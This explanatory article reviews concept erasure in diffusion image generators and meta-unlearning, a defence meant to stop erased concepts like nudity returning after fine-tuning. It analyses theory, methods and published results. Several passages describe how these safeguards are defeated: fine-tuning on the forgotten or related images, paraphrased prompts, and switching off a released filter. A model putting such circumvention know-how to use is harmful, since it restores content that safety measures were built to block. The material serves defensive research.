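# Meta-unlearning for diffusion models: making erased concepts resist relearning

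## What is concept erasure, and why does fine-tuning undo it?

Concept erasure, or unlearning, means changing the weights of a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a cartoon character, or the style of a living painter. The methods discussed here date from 2023 and 2024, and the concepts they erase often come back when someone trains the model further, sometimes on harmless pictures alone. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy, meta-unlearning, which prepares the erased model for such training. Whether it can work depends on what erasure does to a model.

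### How a diffusion model learns to draw

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers take a picture $x$ with its caption $c$ and mix in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. A timestep $t$ fixes the proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that at the largest timesteps almost nothing of the picture is left. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives the noisy picture and the caption and predicts the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

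$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal{D},\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced this simple form, dropping the weights that the underlying probability theory attaches to different timesteps so the network could concentrate on the noisier, harder cases. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

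Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. The prompt influences the image through the model's cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings (lists of numbers), and in each layer two matrices convert the embeddings into "keys" and "values", which the network matches against regions of the image. The developers also replaced some captions with an empty string during training, so the same network can predict noise with or without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution. Image software normally amplifies this difference to make images follow the prompt more closely, but some erasure methods reverse the difference.

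### Why developers edit the weights

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, pointed out that users could switch it off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained the model again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. This only partly helped. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

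Editing the finished weights takes far less compute than retraining, and it leaves no separate filter to delete. The same paper concluded that users therefore could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the weights. Later work on fine-tuning has overturned that claim.

Formal descriptions of erasure usually split the training data into a forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}$, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, which contains everything else and on which the model should perform as before. Erasure then minimises a forgetting loss plus a weighted retention loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The split is partly theoretical, since nobody can list every picture from which a model learned what nudity looks like. Several methods need only the concept's name, because the model can generate the example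 images.

### Four erasure methods

Gao and colleagues built meta-unlearning on top of four existing methods. Two of them retrain the network gradually and two solve an equation.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and uses it as a teacher. For the concept $c$ the teacher supplies the target

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

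where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The bracket is the concept's contribution, and the minus sign steers the prediction away from it, with a strength of $\eta$. After about a thousand training steps, the edited model produces this target by itself when a user asks for the concept.

The names of the ESD variants show which weights are trained and how strongly the concept is pushed away, which is set by $\eta$. ESD-u-1 trains every part of the image network except the cross-attention layers, with $\eta=1$. ESD-u-3 trains the same weights with $\eta=3$, and ESD-f-3 trains the full network, also with $\eta=3$. The u variants leave out cross-attention, where the prompt enters the network. Gandikota and colleagues reasoned that a model may draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the edit should reach the layers that act regardless of the prompt.

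Safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD) has a milder target. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained the prompted prediction to equal the model's own unprompted one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDD}} = \left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\text{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right)\right\|_2^2$$

The stop-gradient operation (sg) keeps the unprompted prediction fixed, so training changes only the prompted one. The prompt "nudity" then has roughly the same effect as an empty prompt. The final model uses a running average of the weights during training, which limits the damage to other abilities. On 5,000 images of bodies, Kim and colleagues counted 74.18% as nude with the original model and 1.68% with SDD. They also disagreed with the ESD paper about which layers to edit. In their test, 14.32% of images were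 nude when ESD edited the cross-attention layers, compared with 43.30% when it edited the other layers.

Unified concept editing (UCE) involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changed only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Write $W^*$ for such a matrix before the edit, $W$ for the new one, $c_f$ for the embedding of a concept to forget, $c_r$ for one to keep and $c_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt. In the notation of Gao and colleagues (with the averages over concepts left out), the edit minimises

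$$\|Wc_f-W^*c_\varnothing\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|Wc_r-W^*c_r\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|W-W^*\|_2^2$$

The forgotten word now produces the output that an empty prompt used to produce, while the words on the keep list still produce what they did before. Finding the edit that does this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes under a minute to compute. However, erasing too many concepts damages the model. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, only from 31.32 to 30.08, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06.

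Reliable and efficient concept erasure (RECE) started from a flaw in UCE. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, asked whether some other embedding $c'$ might give the edited matrices the output that "nudity" gave the original ones. They found it by minimising

$$\sum_i\left\|W_i c'-W_i^*c_f\right\|_2^2+\lambda\|c'\|_2^2$$

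over all the edited matrices $i$. This too has an exact solution, and with $c'$ as its input the "erased" model drew nude images again. RECE therefore erases $c'$ with another UCE edit, looks for a new $c'$, and repeats, all in about three seconds. The penalty on the size of $c'$ protects unrelated images, which deteriorated badly without it. On the I2P prompts a detector counted 646 exposed body parts from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

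UCE had cut the link between a word and a kind of picture, but the existence of $c'$ shows that the network could still draw that kind of picture.

### What happens after further training

People often fine-tune downloaded models to add a product, a face or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects seven erasure methods: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn. With each method, they tried to remove 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), or unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned the erased models for 1,000 steps on images from the same domain that left out the erased concept. For the celebrity task, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities.

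The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after fine-tuning. Each figure is the share of test images in which an automatic detector or classifier found the unwanted content.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three object types | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no usable model |
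| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |

With ESD, fine-tuning on ten unrelated faces brought back nearly all of the hundred erased ones. In a smaller test with MACE and ten erased celebrities, 20 steps were enough, rather than 1,000. However, SDD had erased fewer than half of the celebrities before fine-tuning, and SalUn had barely erased the objects, so there was less erasure to undo in those cases.

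In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) saw the same revival after fine-tuning on ten related concepts in turn, with images of the erased concept screened out. A classifier's detection rate for golf balls rose from 0.00 to 0.54 with ESD and from 0.01 to 0.11 with UCE.

UCE stands out in both studies for how well its erasures survive fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that they last because UCE maps the target directly onto a broader concept (a named celebrity becomes "a person") and confines the edit to cross-attention. But its score on unsafe content was stable, at 0.649 before fine-tuning and 0.670 after, only because the erasure hadn't worked in the first place. UCE also had trouble erasing Van Gogh's style in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, where the detection rate began at 0.31 and ended at 0.53. In the celebrity test, the prompts used each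 person's name, which is exactly what UCE disconnects. The more recent *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that paraphrases which evoke a concept without naming it consistently get past closed-form edits of this kind.

### Why concepts return

Gao and colleagues explain relearning partly by the related concepts that a model retains. A model that can no longer generate "nudity" can still generate "skin", because skin belongs to the retain set and ordinary portraits need it. The model therefore keeps much of what it needs for the erased concept, so fine-tuning has little to restore. Findings on other kinds of network are consistent with this. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes the apparent success of many unlearning methods mainly to a mismatch between a network's last layer of features and the classifier on top of it.

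Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a cause that they could prove, in a model simple enough for algebra. They replaced the network with a single matrix $W$, so that the predicted noise is $Wx_t$. Let $C$ be the set of directions that belong to the forgotten concept, and suppose that the erasure was perfect, so that $W$ produces no output along $C$. The noise in the training pictures still has a component in every direction, including those in $C$. The erased model therefore makes an error there, and a denoising loss penalises errors. If the gradients from fine-tuning span a set of directions $S$, the part of the gradient $\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t$ that falls within $C$ has a minimum size:

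$$\|P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(S,C)}$$

$P_C$ is the projection onto $C$, and $\gamma$ measures how much $S$ and $C$ overlap. A companion result bounds the resulting change in the weights by the same right-hand side divided by $\bar\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the forgotten directions. If the pictures hardly vary in those directions, $\lambda$ is small, the loss surface is shallow, and a weak gradient can move the weights a long way, so harmless data alone does not protect against relearning.

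The paper concludes that some return is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap the forgotten directions at all, but its inequality guarantees somewhat less. It defines $\gamma$ by the smallest overlap, so $\gamma$ drops to zero as soon as one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to everything in $C$, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The theory also assumes perfect erasure by whatever means, so it cannot explain why ESD and UCE fared so differently, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to nonlinear networks. The theory does make the neighbour account precise. Training on "skin" eases the return of "nudity" if it pushes the weights in directions that also serve "nudity".

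### Accidental and malicious fine-tuning

Suriyakumar and colleagues test accidental relearning, in which a hobbyist or company adapts a supposedly safe model for another purpose and the erased concept reappears as a side effect. In malicious fine-tuning, someone deliberately trains the model on examples of the erased concept. Gao and colleagues define this as fine-tuning on a subset of the forget set, and they train their models to resist it.

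Accidental relearning is, at least in principle, a problem of incomplete erasure, because training on images of other things could not revive a concept if nothing of it were left in the network. Better erasure would not stop a malicious user, who supplies images of the concept and decides how long to train. Fine-tuning can teach a diffusion model a subject it has never seen from a handful of images, so even a model that had never learned the concept could acquire it this way. A defence against deliberate relearning has to make the model itself hard to fine-tune on that concept while keeping it easy to fine-tune on everything else.

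## How does meta-unlearning try to stop a model relearning?

Meta-unlearning trains a model against simulated relearning. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on images of the erased concept, measures how well the copy relearned it, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy relearns it less well. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers first used it to make models learn faster.

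### Origins in meta-learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted networks that could pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Their algorithm, MAML, looks for starting weights from which a step or two of ordinary gradient descent already gives good results. For a task with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and a step size $\alpha$, it minimises

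$$\mathcal{L}\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)\right)$$

averaged over many tasks. MAML evaluates the loss at the weights *after* the step but adjusts the weights *before* it. The simulated step is the inner loop, and the adjustment is the outer loop. In a curve-fitting test, a network that Finn and colleagues had trained for one step of adaptation kept improving over further steps.

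In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to publish a language model that would remain useful for a permitted task but be so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary might as well start from random weights. Their algorithm simulates an adversary's fine-tuning in the inner loop. The outer loop then changes the original weights to raise the adversary's loss after that fine-tuning, while keeping the loss on the permitted task low.

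The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies with every pronoun changed to "they" or "their". The permitted task was to name the person's profession, and the harmful task was to infer their gender. After training with 16 simulated steps, the model was hardly better than a random network at learning the harmful task, even though the test adversary could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings. With no simulated steps, the method is the same as an older technique that only erases information from the current model, and this had no apparent effect on the adversary's results. This is good evidence for simulating the fine-tuning instead of just erasing more strongly, though it comes from one small model and one pair of tasks.

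### The training procedure

Gao and colleagues apply the same scheme to image generators. They start from a pretrained model, a forget set and a retain set, and each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ from the forget set, to stand in for a malicious user's images.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary erasure loss at the current weights $\theta$ and multiply it by a factor $\gamma_1$.
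3. Copy the weights to $\theta^{\text{FT}}$ and take $M$ steps of gradient descent on the batch, each with step size $\tau$: $\theta^{\text{FT}}\leftarrow\theta^{\text{FT}}-\tau\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})$.
4. Compute the meta objective on the fine-tuned copy.
5. Backpropagate through the $M$ steps to find how a change in the original weights would have changed that value, and multiply this gradient by $\gamma_2$.
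6. Add the two gradients, update $\theta$ with learning rate $\omega$, and discard the copy.

After $N$ rounds the developer releases $\theta$. The fine-tuned copies exist only to supply gradients.

ESD and SDD erase concepts by gradient descent, so Gao and colleagues train the erasure loss and the meta objective together. This takes 1,000 steps with ESD and 1,500 with SDD, and $\gamma_2$ is 0.05 for ESD-u-1 and 0.1 for the others. UCE and RECE solve an equation instead, so they have no erasure gradient to add in step 2. For these methods, the developer makes the edit first and then runs the loop with the meta objective alone, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The developer can also run this second stage on a model that has already been edited, but it drops the terms UCE used to protect the words on its keep list.

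In their released code, Gao and colleagues divide the retain images into images of concepts related to the erased one and images of unrelated concepts. They do this because they want malicious fine-tuning to damage the related concepts.

### The meta objective

The quantity in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})-\zeta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})\right]$$

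Training minimises this objective, so it tries to increase the losses that have minus signs. After the simulated fine-tuning, the model should still predict noise badly on images of the erased concept. It should also perform worse on the retain set than it did before the fine-tuning, and $\zeta$ sets how much this counts.

The last term in the bracket subtracts the model's retain loss before fine-tuning, so that only the deterioration caused by fine-tuning counts. Without this term, training could lower the objective by ruining the retained abilities before fine-tuning begins, since a model that draws everything badly will probably still do so after a little fine-tuning.

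A short derivation shows what this demands of the released weights. Write $g_F$ for the gradient of the diffusion loss on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$ at $\theta$, and $g_R$ for its gradient on the retain set. One simulated step gives $\theta^{\text{FT}}=\theta-\tau g_F$. When the step is small, each loss changes by roughly the step multiplied by that loss's own gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})-\tau\|g_F\|_2^2$$

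$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta^{\text{FT}};\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})-\tau\,g_F^\top g_R$$

The errors are of order $\tau^2$. Substituting both lines into the meta objective cancels the present retain loss and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\approx\tau\|g_F\|_2^2+\tau\zeta\,g_F^\top g_R-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})$$

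The fine-tuned copy has disappeared, and every term now describes the model at release.

Minimising $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}})$ raises the model's current error on images of the concept, so it only adds to the erasure that ESD or UCE has already done.

Minimising $\tau\|g_F\|_2^2$ shrinks the gradient that a malicious user would follow, so each step of fine-tuning achieves less. The same expansion applied to MAML gives $\mathcal{L}-\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_2^2$, whose gradient term has the opposite sign and so favours steep slopes instead of flat ones. Flatness is hard to combine with a high error because the diffusion loss is a squared error, and its gradient normally grows with the error. Training therefore has to find a high plateau, where the model is badly wrong about the concept but small changes to the weights hardly help. Henderson and colleagues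 similarly pictured their blocked model at a poor local optimum or a saddle point that gradient descent is slow to leave.

The product $g_F^\top g_R$ is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Training on one set then also improves the model on the other, as expected for "nudity" and "skin". Minimising the product pushes the angle past 90 degrees, so that training on the erased concept harms the retained ones, which is the intended self-destruction. Because the product is symmetric, a small training step on the retain set would also raise the loss on the erased concept. Harmless fine-tuning on related pictures should therefore reinforce the erasure, at least at first.

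*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes a similar trap for text, in which the gradients for harmful and benign tasks oppose each other. It also gives a reason to combine the trap with extra erasure. A short fine-tuning run may end before much damage has built up, and unlearning the harmful task as well means that an attacker needs a longer run.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the gradients come to oppose each other. They tracked the product of the gradients over 100 steps of meta-unlearning on a UCE-edited model, training only the first cross-attention layer and normalising the gradients. The product fluctuated a lot, but a fitted line sloped downwards. This trend is in the right direction, but self-destruction requires the product to be below zero, and a single layer is a small part of the network.

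### A worked example

Suppose the model has only two weights, and a malicious user takes one step with $\tau=0.01$. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before meta-unlearning | After meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient $g_F$ | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Retain gradient $g_R$ | (2, 1) | (2, −4) |
| $\|g_F\|_2^2$ | 25 | 1 |
| $g_F^\top g_R$ | 10 | −2 |
| Change in forget loss | −0.25 | −0.01 |
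| Change in retain loss | −0.10 | +0.02 |

Before meta-unlearning, the step lowers the forget loss by about 0.25 and, as a side effect, the retain loss by 0.10. Afterwards, the forget gradient is a fifth as long, so the same step lowers the forget loss by a twenty-fifth as much, because the gradient's length determines both how far the weights move and how much the loss changes per unit of movement. The angle between the forget and retain gradients has also grown from about 27 to 117 degrees, so the step now raises the retain loss.

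The user could compensate for the small gradient by taking steps 25 times as large. As far as the linear approximation holds, this restores the fall of 0.25 in the forget loss, but it also raises the retain loss by 0.50. Larger steps easily offset a small gradient alone, but opposed gradients are harder to get around because the retain loss rises in proportion to the fall in the forget loss.

### The price of differentiating through training

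Step 5 is the expensive part of the procedure. The simulated step uses a gradient, so working out how it depends on the original weights means differentiating that gradient again. With one step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}})=\left(I-\tau H\right)\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. For a network with hundreds of millions of weights, nobody could store $H$. Software can compute its product with a vector directly, at the cost of an additional backward pass through the network. With $M$ steps there are $M$ such factors to multiply, one for each intermediate set of weights. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, point out that a direct calculation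 has to store the whole trajectory, which soon exhausts memory.

One shortcut is to leave out the Hessian $H$. When Finn and colleagues did this with MAML, the computation ran about 33% faster and accuracy on a one-example image classification test fell only from 48.70% to 48.07%. Meta-unlearning would probably lose more, since two of its three terms involve gradients. The full gradient of $\tau\|g_F\|_2^2$ is $2\tau Hg_F$, but to the same order the shortcut gives only $\tau Hg_F$, so it would flatten the loss half as strongly. It would still turn the retain gradient away from the forget gradient, but it would no longer turn the forget gradient away from the retain gradient.

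Li and colleagues used a different method for their own defence, ResAlign. They treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution to an optimisation problem that balances lowering the fine-tuning loss against staying close to the starting weights. The gradient then depends only on the final weights, so the intermediate models can be discarded. Five rounds of a simple iterative solver are enough to approximate the gradient.

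### Where the argument is weak

In the approximate objective, the current forget loss has a coefficient of 1, while both gradient terms carry the small factor $\tau$. As $\tau$ shrinks, meta-unlearning turns into plain training to get images of the concept wrong. Part of a meta-unlearned model's resistance to relearning might therefore come from more thorough initial erasure rather than from the simulation. The natural control is a model trained with $M=0$. Henderson and colleagues included this control for their method, but Gao and colleagues tested $M$ only at 1, 3 and 5. ResAlign's objective separates the two effects, with one term for how harmful the model is now and another, separately weighted, for how much more harmful it becomes after fine-tuning.

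The baseline cancels the retain loss, which removes the incentive to damage benign abilities before release but, to first order, adds no incentive to preserve them. In the second stage for UCE and RECE, the meta objective is the only loss, so the low learning rate has to limit the damage. Training also has no natural stopping point, because the error on the forget set can grow without limit.

Self-destruction may also be a weak deterrent. In the worked example, the forget loss still falls, only more slowly, and a malicious user wants a low forget loss. Damage to related concepts such as "skin" should in theory hold relearning back, but the pictures the user trains on contain skin. If the model's error on those pictures is falling, it is regaining whatever it needs to draw them, even if its ordinary portraits are getting worse. Self-destruction should therefore deter someone who wants a good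 all-round generator more than someone who wants only the erased concept.

Legitimate users might also trigger the self-destruction. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), which proposes a rival defence, objects that self-destruction "cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate adaptation". The formula doesn't support this in general. Pictures of dogs need not produce a gradient that resembles $g_F$, and if they don't, nothing in the objective makes training on them harmful. The objection is stronger for legitimate data closer to the forget set, such as anatomical drawings, whose gradients could resemble those of the forget set.

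The most serious limitation is that the approximation describes the slopes at the released weights, and fine-tuning soon moves away from them. Gao and colleagues say that the formula still holds for several simulated steps with $M\tau$ in place of $\tau$, but this is true only while the gradient stays roughly constant. Even from a plateau, the gradient can grow quickly. If the loss curves downwards in some direction with a second derivative of −5, each step of size 0.01 makes the gradient in that direction 1.05 times as large. The fivefold reduction in the worked example would then be gone after 33 steps, and Gao and colleagues fine-tune for up to 300 in their tests. The derivation also doesn't show that the two gradients stay opposed over that distance.

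Protection can last for more fine-tuning steps than were simulated in training. Henderson and colleagues simulated 16 steps, and the protection lasted beyond that when they tested it with 1,000 real steps. However, simulating more steps does not always help. Gao and colleagues found that increasing $M$, the number of simulated steps, weakened the resistance.

The optimiser also matters. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but many people fine-tune with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Making every gradient five times smaller would barely slow Adam down. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResAlign model on one set of harmless images, 1.18% of its outputs for sexual prompts were inappropriate with plain gradient descent and 6.87% with Adam.

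Their experiments also suggest that simulated fine-tuning works much better when it is varied. Without simulated fine-tuning, their model gave inappropriate images for 22.66% of sexual prompts after real fine-tuning on harmless pictures. Adding the simulation lowered this only to 18.26%. When they also varied the simulated data, the figure fell to 3.22%, and varying the learning rate, number of steps and optimiser brought it to 1.86%. Meta-unlearning also samples new batches, but always from images of the erased concept, and its published algorithm keeps the step size and number of steps fixed.

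## How well did it work in the authors' experiments?

Gao and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in six ways, each with and without meta-unlearning, and then fine-tuned all twelve models on images of nudity. The meta-unlearned models generated less nudity than their counterparts at every stage. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, though, five of the six meta-unlearned models still generated nudity for at least a quarter of the test prompts.

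### The set-up

The six baselines were the three ESD variants, SDD, UCE and RECE. Stable Diffusion itself generated the forget and retain images for meta-unlearning. The images for the later fine-tuning came from FLUX.1, a newer generator, so they differed from the ones in the simulated fine-tuning. Of the two harmful sets, HRM-s contains images from a single prompt and HRM-m contains images from several. A benign set, CLEAN, shows dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. Fine-tuning lasted 50, 100, 200 or 300 steps, always at the same learning rate.

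The nudity score is the percentage of images that a detector marks as nude when the model runs on I2P's nudity prompts. *To Generate or Not?* (2023), one of two papers from which Gao and colleagues took their detector, lists 142 such prompts, and every nudity score Gao and colleagues report matches a whole number of images out of 142. Gong and colleagues, who used the same prompts, explain that each had already scored highly for nudity. The original model therefore scores 97.18%, or 138 images out of 142. These prompts are a much harder test than I2P as a whole, where most prompts produce no nudity from the same model.

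### Nudity after fine-tuning

The table gives the nudity scores for five of the six methods. "Plain" means the erasure method alone, and "meta" means the same method with meta-unlearning.

| Method | Before | HRM-m, 50 steps | HRM-m, 300 steps | HRM-s, 50 steps | HRM-s, 300 steps | CLEAN, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1, plain | 6.34 | 19.01 | 34.51 | 23.24 | 53.52 | 14.79 |
| ESD-u-1, meta | 0.00 | 8.45 | 26.06 | 4.23 | 38.03 | 4.23 |
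| ESD-f-3, plain | 6.34 | 32.39 | 55.63 | 47.89 | 59.86 | 14.79 |
| ESD-f-3, meta | 0.00 | 2.11 | 33.10 | 5.63 | 35.92 | 5.63 |
| SDD, plain | 1.41 | 33.10 | 54.23 | 42.96 | 53.52 | 18.31 |
| SDD, meta | 0.00 | 20.42 | 48.59 | 15.49 | 35.21 | 7.75 |
| UCE, plain | 16.90 | 36.62 | 36.62 | 28.17 | 57.75 | 26.76 |
| UCE, meta | 1.41 | 24.65 | 25.35 | 18.31 | 42.96 | 4.23 |
| RECE, plain | 4.93 | 16.20 | 22.54 | 11.27 | 22.54 | 7.75 |
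| RECE, meta | 4.23 | 7.04 | 13.38 | 5.63 | 15.49 | 5.63 |

ESD-f-3 gives the most striking result. After 50 steps on HRM-m, the plain erased model failed on about a third of the 142 prompts, while the meta-unlearned model failed on three. After 300 steps, the meta-unlearned model failed on 33.10%, roughly the plain model's rate after 50. SDD gained much less from meta-unlearning on the same images. RECE with meta-unlearning was the most resistant to relearning, but RECE was also the most resistant method without it.

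The paper compares plain and meta-unlearned models after fine-tuning in 72 settings (six methods, three datasets and four fine-tuning lengths). The meta-unlearned model has the lower score in all of them. The settings aren't independent, because they reuse the same twelve models, but chance is unlikely to explain such a uniform result.

The size of any single gap is less certain. Each of the 142 images changes a score by 0.7 points, and the sampling error for a score near 30% is about 4 points, not counting variation between fine-tuning runs. The paper gives one figure per setting, without error bars. Some scores swing widely as the number of steps changes. Plain ESD-f-3 scored 51.41 after 100 steps on HRM-s, 40.14 after 200 and 59.86 after 300. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), five repeats with different random seeds had standard deviations below 3% on unsafe-content tests of erased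 models, so a careful test can be steadier than this. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), which tested nudity erasure on 200 prompts with both 200 and 4,000 images per method, concludes that a reliable test must vary the starting noise as well as the prompts.

### A lower start or slower relearning?

A lower score after fine-tuning may mean that the model relearns more slowly, or only that the first term of the meta objective had already erased more. Subtracting each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards helps to separate the two. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but its figures for HRM-m give the following rises, in percentage points.

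| Method | First 50 steps, plain | First 50 steps, meta | All 300 steps, plain | All 300 steps, meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 12.67 | 8.45 | 28.17 | 26.06 |
| ESD-u-3 | 23.24 | 3.52 | 30.28 | 26.76 |
| ESD-f-3 | 26.05 | 2.11 | 49.29 | 33.10 |
| SDD | 31.69 | 20.42 | 52.82 | 48.59 |
| UCE | 19.72 | 23.24 | 19.72 | 23.94 |
| RECE | 11.27 | 2.81 | 17.61 | 9.15 |

With ESD-u-1, the score rises almost as much over 300 steps with meta-unlearning as without it. The difference of 2.11 points is three images. The method's final advantage is twelve images, nine of which were there before fine-tuning began. With UCE, the score rises slightly more with meta-unlearning than without it, but this depends on when the comparison is made, because plain UCE's score fell from 47.89 to 36.62 between steps 200 and 300. At step 200, the rise is 30.99 points without the method and 28.87 with it. On HRM-s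 over 300 steps, it is 40.85 without and 41.55 with. For UCE, meta-unlearning seems to have improved the erasure (from 24 nude images to 2 before any fine-tuning) without slowing relearning.

The slowing is clearer for ESD-f-3, at a third, and for RECE, at a half. It is also clearer for SDD on HRM-s, where the rise shrinks from 52.11 to 35.21, but SDD shows hardly any slowing on HRM-m.

Meta-unlearning slows relearning mostly early in fine-tuning. Averaged over the six methods, the gap between plain and meta-unlearned models on HRM-m is 5.6 points before fine-tuning, 16.3 after 50 steps and 10.7 after 300. One would expect this if the training had flattened the loss only near the released weights. On HRM-s the gap shrinks less, from 19.8 points at 50 steps to 14.9 at 300.

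The subtraction has its own weakness, because a score of zero does not show how far a model is from drawing nudity. A deeply erased model might need dozens of steps before the detector finds anything, even if each step changes it as much as before. Plain SDD is some evidence that this does not explain everything. It started with only two nude images out of 142 but reached 33.10% within 50 steps, so a score near zero does not by itself make relearning slow.

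The method delays relearning by a limited number of steps. Meta-unlearned ESD-u-3 took 200 steps on HRM-m to reach 26.76%, which the plain model reached in 50. But Suriyakumar and colleagues ran ordinary, harmless fine-tuning for 1,000 steps, and a malicious user can continue for as long as they like.

### Results with other detectors

Gao and colleagues also scored the ESD-f-3 models with two broader detectors. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker gives the percentage of images it flags as harmful. A detector from the organisation LAION rates how harmful each image is, and they averaged the ratings. The table shows the scores before fine-tuning and after 50 and 300 steps on HRM-m.

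| Detector | Original model | Plain erasure | Meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector | 97.18 | 6.34 → 32.39 → 55.63 | 0.00 → 2.11 → 33.10 |
| Safety checker | 71.13 | 8.45 → 39.44 → 57.75 | 2.82 → 8.45 → 43.66 |
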